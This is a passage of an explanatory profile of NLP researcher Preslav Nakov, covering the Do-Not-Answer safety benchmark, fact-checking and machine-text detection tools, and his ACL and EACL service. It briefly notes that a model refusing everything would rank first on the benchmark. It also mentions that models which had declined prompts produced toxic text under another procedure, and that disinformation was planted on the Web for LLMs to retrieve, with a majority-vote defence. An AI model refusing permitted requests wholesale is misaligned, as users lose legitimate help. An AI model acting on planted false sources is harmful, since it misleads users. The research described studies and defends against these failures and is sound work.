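Wang and colleagues also trained a small program to judge the answers. Its harmfulness labels matched people's 98.1% of the time, close to GPT-4's 98.4%. However, about 96.6% of the answers were harmless, so a program that labeled every answer harmless would have done nearly as well. On a measure that gives harmful and harmless answers equal weight, the small program scored 80.4 and GPT-4 scored 87.1.

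A harmful answer on this test is useful evidence of a gap in a model's safeguards, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that refused everything would rank first, because the test has no harmless prompts that a model should answer. They tested only single questions in English, not repeated attempts or tricks by a determined user. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, a separate 2023 audit, found that models which had declined some of these prompts still produced highly toxic text under a different procedure. The prompts are also designed for models that can only write text, whereas many current models can use other software and act on what they find.

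Nakov describes Do-Not-Answer as "at the core of the safety mechanisms" of MBZUAI's own models. If developers train a model on its prompts, the model's score on them no longer shows how it would treat dangerous requests it hasn't seen.

Later versions cover languages other than English. Nakov's 2025 slides mention Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, Hindi, German, Kazakh and Russian. For the Chinese version, the team translated the questions and replaced foreign details, so that "Mary" became "Zhang Wei". They then added questions about regionally sensitive matters, including politics and disputed history, which brought the total to 1,014 questions.

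### Checking a model's answers

An LLM can also do harm by confidently stating something false, which researchers call hallucination. Nakov's group has built several tools to catch such errors. Factcheck-GPT, which his colleagues developed along with a test collection called Factcheck-Bench, shows the usual approach. His slides use the question "Who is the king of Canada?" Suppose a model replies, "Charles III. He has been king since 2021."

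1. The program splits the reply into separate claims and makes each one understandable by itself. The second becomes "Charles III has been king of Canada since 2021."
2. It sets aside opinions and claims that aren't worth checking.
3. It searches for evidence on each remaining claim, and decides whether each piece supports the claim, partly supports it, refutes it or is irrelevant.
4. It judges the claim true or false, and proposes a correction, here replacing 2021 with 2022.
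5. It rewrites the reply with the corrections.

This closely resembles Nakov's 2020 formula for checking news. One weakness is that a search may return false pages. In his April 2025 slides, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, Nakov warns of people planting disinformation on the Web for LLMs to find. One of the two defences he rates best is to divide the retrieved pages into groups, get an answer from each, and take the majority answer. This works only if the false pages are a minority.

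OpenFactCheck lets developers assemble their own checker from such components and compare the factuality of different models. LM-Polygraph uses fewer resources and estimates the uncertainty of a model's output. But a model can assign high confidence to a false answer, so low uncertainty doesn't replace outside evidence.

### Who wrote this, and can a machine write the correction?

In *Human or AI?*, Nakov presented two newer systems. The first, ExaGPT, tries to tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a text, and to show its reasons. Teachers have accused students of cheating on the strength of such programs, and most give only a verdict. Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *ExaGPT*, instead compare passages of up to 20 tokens with a store of texts of known origin. For each passage, the program finds the 10 most similar ones and calculates the share that came from an LLM. It then divides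 the text into passages that are long and have close matches, and averages their shares:

score(text) = average over passages of [LLM-written matches ÷ 10]

If a text has three passages with 9, 7 and 2 LLM-written matches, its score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.6. The program labels the text machine-written if the score is above a set threshold, and the user can read the matches.

When set to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, ExaGPT had an accuracy of about 92.7% in tests on ChatGPT's texts, 92.3% on GPT-4's and 70.8% on those of Dolly, an older open model. It did much worse on unfamiliar material. With only scientific papers in its store, it scored 50.4% on Wikipedia articles, no better than guessing. Mixing sources in the store raised its average across four kinds of text to 83.6%.

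The evidence that the program's explanations help people is weak. Four annotators looked at its reasons and judged whether its verdict was right. They were correct 61.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the best rival program and 50% for guessing. With 96 texts per program, the lead over that rival is four texts. All four annotators had a background in NLP, so teachers might do worse. Koike and colleagues say that nobody should treat a detector's output as proof when deciding on a punishment.

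The second system, Qraft, drafts the articles in which fact-checkers explain their verdicts to the public. Nakov developed it with colleagues, including staff at three fact-checking organisations, and *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) describes how it works. People supply the claim, the verdict and the evidence. One LLM takes notes on the evidence and plans the article, a second writes it, and a third edits it, generating 10 questions for the second before listing changes. The editing can run for five rounds, and a finished article costs about six cents.

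Professional fact-checkers rated articles on 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written each article. An LLM had already rated a larger set of articles on other claims. All scores are out of five.

| Writer | Use of evidence, LLM's rating | Use of evidence, experts' rating | Fit to publish, experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with one prompt | 4.11 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Storm, another multi-step system | 4.32 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
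| Qraft | 4.56 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Human fact-checkers | | 4.79 | 4.83 |

The experts saw little difference between Qraft and a single prompt, and preferred the single prompt's use of evidence. In one article, Qraft gave the amount of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels but didn't explain how this answered the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was natural. The experts said a full draft gave them ideas for structuring an article but saved them little time, because they would have to check everything. They were more interested in a system they could guide at each step.

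### From spam filters to safe models

When he arrived at MBZUAI, Nakov was confident that technology could contain fake news. In July 2022 he compared fake news to spam, which still exists but rarely bothers anyone because filters catch most of it. He expected fake news to persist too, but said "we can make it largely irrelevant". That December, MBZUAI's *The war on fake news can be won* (2022) reported his argument that AI could spot false stories before they spread widely and identify Web domains to block.

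The comparison between spam and false news has some merit, since both often come from repeat offenders and a filter can be useful without catching everything. But most people want their spam removed, while many readers choose misleading news and pass it on to friends. Mistakes are also more serious, because blocking a legitimate newspaper does far more damage than losing an advertisement. Nakov's 2018 system for rating outlets misjudged about one in three, which is much too often for automatic blocking. A filter for falsehood would also miss propaganda that relies on facts.

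LLMs have made false news harder to filter, and by April 2025 it was clearly still not filtered as well as spam. In slides from that month, Nakov cites research in which fake-news detectors tended to mark true stories as false if a machine had written them, and false stories as true if a person had. He also describes the public as "unprepared & unprotected".

He nevertheless remained hopeful about LLMs, telling MBZUAI in January 2024, at the start of a year of major elections, "I'm optimistic that this isn't going to get out of control." He also said that people couldn't make full use of LLMs until researchers solved the models' factuality problems. He wanted social media platforms and LLMs to include safety and fact-checking mechanisms, and thought that teaching people to be sceptical could have a major effect.

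By 2025 Nakov had combined these concerns into a broader argument about how to build LLMs, which he repeated in an invited talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. He argues that models should be open, language-specific, safe, factual and specialised. He uses "open" to mean fully transparent, as in LLM360, a project he contributed to. He doesn't expect one model to serve every purpose. For safety, he recommends cleaning the training data, training the model to respond safely, adding safety instructions to each conversation, and filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

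The last two stages are less dependable when a model is open, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the added instructions or filters, leaving only the protection built in during training. Sahu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their safeguards weren't foolproof, and urged anyone adopting Jais to do more safety tests.

In these talks, Nakov says little about what governments should do. He lists "regulation" among other remedies in his 2025 slides but doesn't say which rules he would support. He doesn't discuss a catastrophe such as humans losing control of AI in any of these talks or interviews. He comes closest in the introduction to *Do-Not-Answer*, where he and his co-authors mention cyberattacks and instructions for terrorism as reasons to test models for dangerous capabilities.

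## What has he done for the research community, with whom, and how has he been honored?

Nakov has held posts in the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for more than a decade. ACL publishes two journals, holds a conference every summer, and has special interest groups and chapters for Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific. Researchers in natural language processing publish mainly at conferences, so the people who run them have a lot of influence over careers. The posts are not lucrative. According to ACL's *Officer Duties*, members of the executive committee pay for their own travel to its meetings, normally from research grants.

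| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Board member, SIGLEX (the group on the lexicon) |
| 2016–2019 | Secretary, SIGLEX |
| Until 2022 | President, SIGLEX |
| From March 2018 | Secretary, SIGSLAV (the group on Slavic languages) |
| 2019–2022 | Advisory board member, EACL (the European chapter) |
| 2021–2022 | Program co-chair, ACL 2022 |
| 2023–2024 | Chair-elect, EACL |
| 2025–2026 | Chair, EACL |

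His dissertation was about the lexicon, or words and their meanings. He joined the board of SIGLEX in 2013 and served as its secretary before becoming president. According to SIGLEX, Steven Bethard of the University of Arizona succeeded him as president in 2022, although *About Preslav Nakov*, a profile on the academic hosting site bepress, still lists Nakov in the role.

SIGSLAV is much smaller. It promotes research and language resources for the Slavic languages, and in 2018 it had 124 members and no money, according to ACL's *2018Q3 Reports* (2018). Snajder (2018) reported in *Results of SIGSLAV elections* that only 53 people voted in the election that made Nakov secretary. He still held the post in 2021 (ACL, *2021Q3 Reports*, 2021), and a later biography, the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences' *Prof Preslav Nakov*, also lists it.

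According to the bepress profile, he has also served as an action editor for both of ACL's journals, overseeing the review of individual papers. The profile lists several other editorial posts in speech processing, affective computing and AI.

### Choosing the papers for ACL 2022

Nakov, Aline Villavicencio and Smaranda Muresan were the program chairs of ACL 2022, the society's 60th annual meeting, in Dublin (ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021)). Program chairs pick the senior reviewers, oversee the reviewing and make the final decision on which papers to accept. They also choose the invited speakers and decide which authors give talks and which present posters. ACL's guide to the job, *Program Chair*, calls an acceptance rate below 20% unusually low and one of 30% unusually high.

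ACL 2022 was the first conference to rely entirely on ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that several conferences share. Authors send a paper to the service, where reviewers assess it and a senior reviewer sums up their opinions. The authors can then "commit" the paper and its reviews to a conference, whose chairs accept or reject it. Authors who don't commit their paper can revise it or try a later conference.

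The change caused trouble, which the three chairs described in a blog post for ACL (2021). The November deadline alone brought 2,917 papers. The chairs and the service, expecting a rush, had increased the number of reviewers from 1,273 to 3,433 in a month. But the program that matched reviewers to papers left 984 people out of the first round of assignments because they hadn't imported a list of publications, and running it again would have taken too long. Many of the remaining reviewers got five papers each, and the chairs moved their deadline from 16 to 27 December.

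The conference received 3,378 submissions and accepted 701 (20.8%) for the main program, according to ACL's *Conference Acceptance Rates*. Another 361 went into *Findings*, a companion volume for papers not accepted for the main program.

Two-step reviewing makes acceptance rates hard to interpret, because some authors collect reviews and then take their papers elsewhere. The ACL 2022 chairs planned to publish two rates, one based on the conference authors named when they submitted and the other on the papers they committed. EACL 2024 accepted 226 papers for its main program, which was 20.3% of the 1,114 potential candidates in ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025) but 48% of the 474 that authors had committed.

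### Chairing the European chapter

EACL began in 1982, when European members faced high bank charges, expensive post and meetings held only in North America. Its members now include researchers in the Middle East and Africa, which have no chapters of their own, so someone who works in Abu Dhabi can lead this European organisation.

Nakov became chair-elect of the European Chapter of the ACL (EACL) without a ballot on 1 January 2023 because nobody stood against him, as Rehm (2022) announced in *News regarding the European Chapter of ACL*. The chair-elect becomes chair after two years, according to EACL's *Legal and Foundational*. Terms last two years and start on 1 January under the *Constitution of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. His term as chair therefore began on 1 January 2025 and should end on 31 December 2026. Anna Korhonen of the University of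 Cambridge, who was president of SIGLEX while he was its secretary, is due to succeed him. The nominating committee has proposed Malvina Nissim of the University of Groningen as the next chair-elect, according to EACL's secretary, Nina Tahmasebi.

The preface to the proceedings of EACL (2024) calls Nakov the chapter's president for 2024. This seems to be a mistake, because the chapter's own list names Roberto Basili as chair for both 2023 and 2024.

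The chair leads a board that decides where the chapter's conferences take place, what they cost to attend and who organises them. ACL's executive committee, which includes the EACL chair, can review those decisions (ACL). In 2025 Nakov and Tahmasebi invited bids to host the next conference in a venue that could hold 1,000 people. The conference went to Rabat, Morocco, and EACL (2026) was the chapter's first in Africa.

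### Running research contests

Nakov has also organised many shared tasks, contests in which research teams work on the same problem with the same data. The organisers label a collection of examples and release most of it for the teams to train their programs on, then release the rest without labels. Each team submits its program's answers, and the organisers score them all the same way, publish a ranking and usually ask the teams to explain their methods. This makes it easier to tell whose method is better, because researchers otherwise often test on different data.

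He co-chaired SemEval, an annual series of contests on the meaning of language, from 2014 to 2016, according to ACL. He also helped run individual SemEval contests, including one on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, held every year from 2013 to 2017.

OffensEval, a 2019 SemEval contest on offensive language, was one of the most popular. Nakov organised it with Marcos Zampieri and others. They collected 14,100 English tweets, paid online workers to label them, and kept 860 for the test. About 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted answers. There were three questions:

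| Question | Possible answers | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet offensive? | Yes or no | 0.829 |
| If so, does it insult or threaten a target? | Yes or no | 0.755 |
| If so, what is the target? | A person, a group or something else | 0.660 |

The score, called macro-F1, is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the program's uses of that answer that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the true cases that it finds. The organisers had a good reason not to use simple accuracy, because 620 of the 860 test tweets were inoffensive, so a program that called every tweet inoffensive would be right 72% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.838 for inoffensive tweets and 0 for offensive ones, for a macro-F1 of only 0.419.

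Seven of the ten best teams on the first question used BERT, a language model that Google had released a few months earlier. This kind of result can quickly lead a whole field to change its methods. However, the best entry on the second question relied on handwritten rules. The organisers had found the tweets by searching for particular words and phrases, many of them political, so a program that did well on them might do worse on ordinary conversation.

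The data from a contest remain useful after it ends. In 2022, teams competed to identify the heroes, villains and victims in memes about US politics and COVID-19. Nakov, by then at MBZUAI, and colleagues later built a program that beat the best single system in the contest by 1%, a small lead given that they could study the earlier entries first.

Nakov's other long-running series is CheckThat!, which he helped start in 2018 at CLEF, a European forum for testing search and language technology. It divides a fact-checker's work into contests, such as picking out claims worth checking, finding earlier fact-checks and deciding whether a claim is true. The first edition used political debates and speeches in English and Arabic. The eighth, in 2025, included numerical claims and social media posts that refer to scientific papers.

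That edition also had a contest on claim normalization, a task that Megha Sundriyal, Tanmoy Chakraborty and Nakov introduced in 2023. Social media posts often obscure a claim with jokes, hashtags and anger, so a program has to rewrite the post as one plain statement that someone can check. Their original dataset paired more than 6,000 posts with rewritten claims.

### The people he has worked with

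Nakov's main collaborators have changed with his jobs. He worked with his doctoral adviser, Marti Hearst, on citances and noun compounds, and with Hwee Tou Ng on translation between related languages. At QCRI he began a long partnership with James Glass, who leads a speech and language group at MIT. The two worked on rating news outlets, and in 2018 Nakov became lead investigator of QCRI's second project with MIT.

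Giovanni Da San Martino and Alberto Barrón-Cedeño, Nakov's colleagues in Doha, developed the method of marking propaganda techniques in individual passages with him and helped run CheckThat!. Nakov and Da San Martino kept working together after Nakov left Qatar. In 2024 they and 16 others presented FRAPPE, a public website for comparing how outlets and countries frame a topic and try to persuade readers. Firoj Alam, also at QCRI, worked with Nakov on a collection of tweets about COVID-19. Besides truth, its labels covered questions such as whether a tweet could do harm and whether the government should pay attention to it. Alam later became one of the main organisers of CheckThat!.

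Ivan Koychev of Sofia University took part in the studies of Bulgarian trolls. He, Momchil Hardalov and Nakov also worked on programs that interpret requests to a digital assistant. These programs must recognise what the user wants, such as a restaurant booking, and pick out details like the city and the number of guests. They trained one model to do both, because knowing one helps to identify the other.

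At MBZUAI, Yuxia Wang was first author on *Do-Not-Answer*, and Timothy Baldwin was a co-author. Wang also led M4, a study of machine-written text, with Nakov, Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and 12 others. Gurevych, Wang and Nakov also wrote a survey, with others, of ways to estimate an LLM's confidence and make it match how often the model is right.

He has also worked with researchers outside these groups. With Min-Yen Kan of the National University of Singapore and others, he tested how a question-answering system performs when someone uses an LLM to fill its sources with false information. Its performance fell by up to 87%. With the MIT physicist Marin Soljačić, he worked on reducing the computation neural networks need. Their method found which comparisons between words a network could skip, and cut that part of the computation by 90% in language modelling without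 making the results worse.

Nakov is now usually a senior partner in this research. The ACL Anthology, the society's online archive, has 12 of his papers from conferences in the first half of 2024. He is the last author on six and the first author on none.

### Prizes and other honors

Two of Nakov's prizes were for him personally, and the others were for work he did with co-authors.

| Year | Prize | For |
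|---|---|---|
| 2003 | John Atanasoff award | Achievements in developing the information society |
| 2011 | Young Researcher Award, RANLP | His research as a young scientist |
| 2019 | Best poster, SocInfo | A conference poster |
| 2020 | Best long research paper, CIKM | FANG, on detecting fake news |
| 2022 | Best paper, WebSci | Probably a study of propaganda on Twitter |
| 2024 | Best resource paper, EACL | M4, on detecting machine-written text |

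Nakov was the first winner of the Atanasoff award, which he received while still a doctoral student at Berkeley. The President of Bulgaria gives the award, named after an American computer pioneer whose father was Bulgarian, and doesn't give it for a particular piece of work. Nakov also received the young researcher award from RANLP, an NLP conference held in Bulgaria.

FANG, which Nakov developed with Van-Hoang Nguyen, Kazunari Sugiyama and Kan, uses how people share a news story to help predict whether it is fake. The program builds a network that links users who follow each other, outlets to the stories they publish, and users to the stories they discuss. It also records whether each user supports or denies the story and how soon they respond. It then learns a list of numbers to represent each user, story and outlet, so that closely connected ones get similar numbers, and bases its prediction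 on these. This can help detect a false story whose text looks normal. However, much of the evidence appears only after people have begun to share the story, and Nakov's ratings of outlets were meant to help before then.

His biographies don't name the WebSci paper, but it was probably *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, which he wrote with Kristina Hristakieva, Da San Martino and others. They studied tweets about the 2019 British general election and measured how much propaganda each group of accounts spread and how closely its accounts coordinated. Supporters of a cause may coordinate openly and honestly, so coordination alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

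M4, a large collection of human-written and machine-written texts covering several LLMs, languages and kinds of writing, won its prize as a resource for other researchers. Wang and her colleagues used it to show that detectors do much worse on subjects or LLMs missing from their training data, and tend to mistake machine-written text for human writing in those cases. Nakov was EACL's chair-elect when its conference gave M4 the prize, but under ACL's guidelines the program chairs and senior reviewers choose the winners.

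The bepress profile lists lesser distinctions alongside these prizes. A demonstration at ACL 2020 and a SemEval paper from the same year received honorable mentions. Nakov himself received one in AI 2000, which ranks researchers by how often others cite their papers. Citations measure attention, and a paper that introduces a popular contest can collect hundreds from the teams that enter. The profile also lists a 2021 Facebook Faculty Research Award, which is research funding, and a win in a 2020 Qatari competition for working demonstrations of AI.
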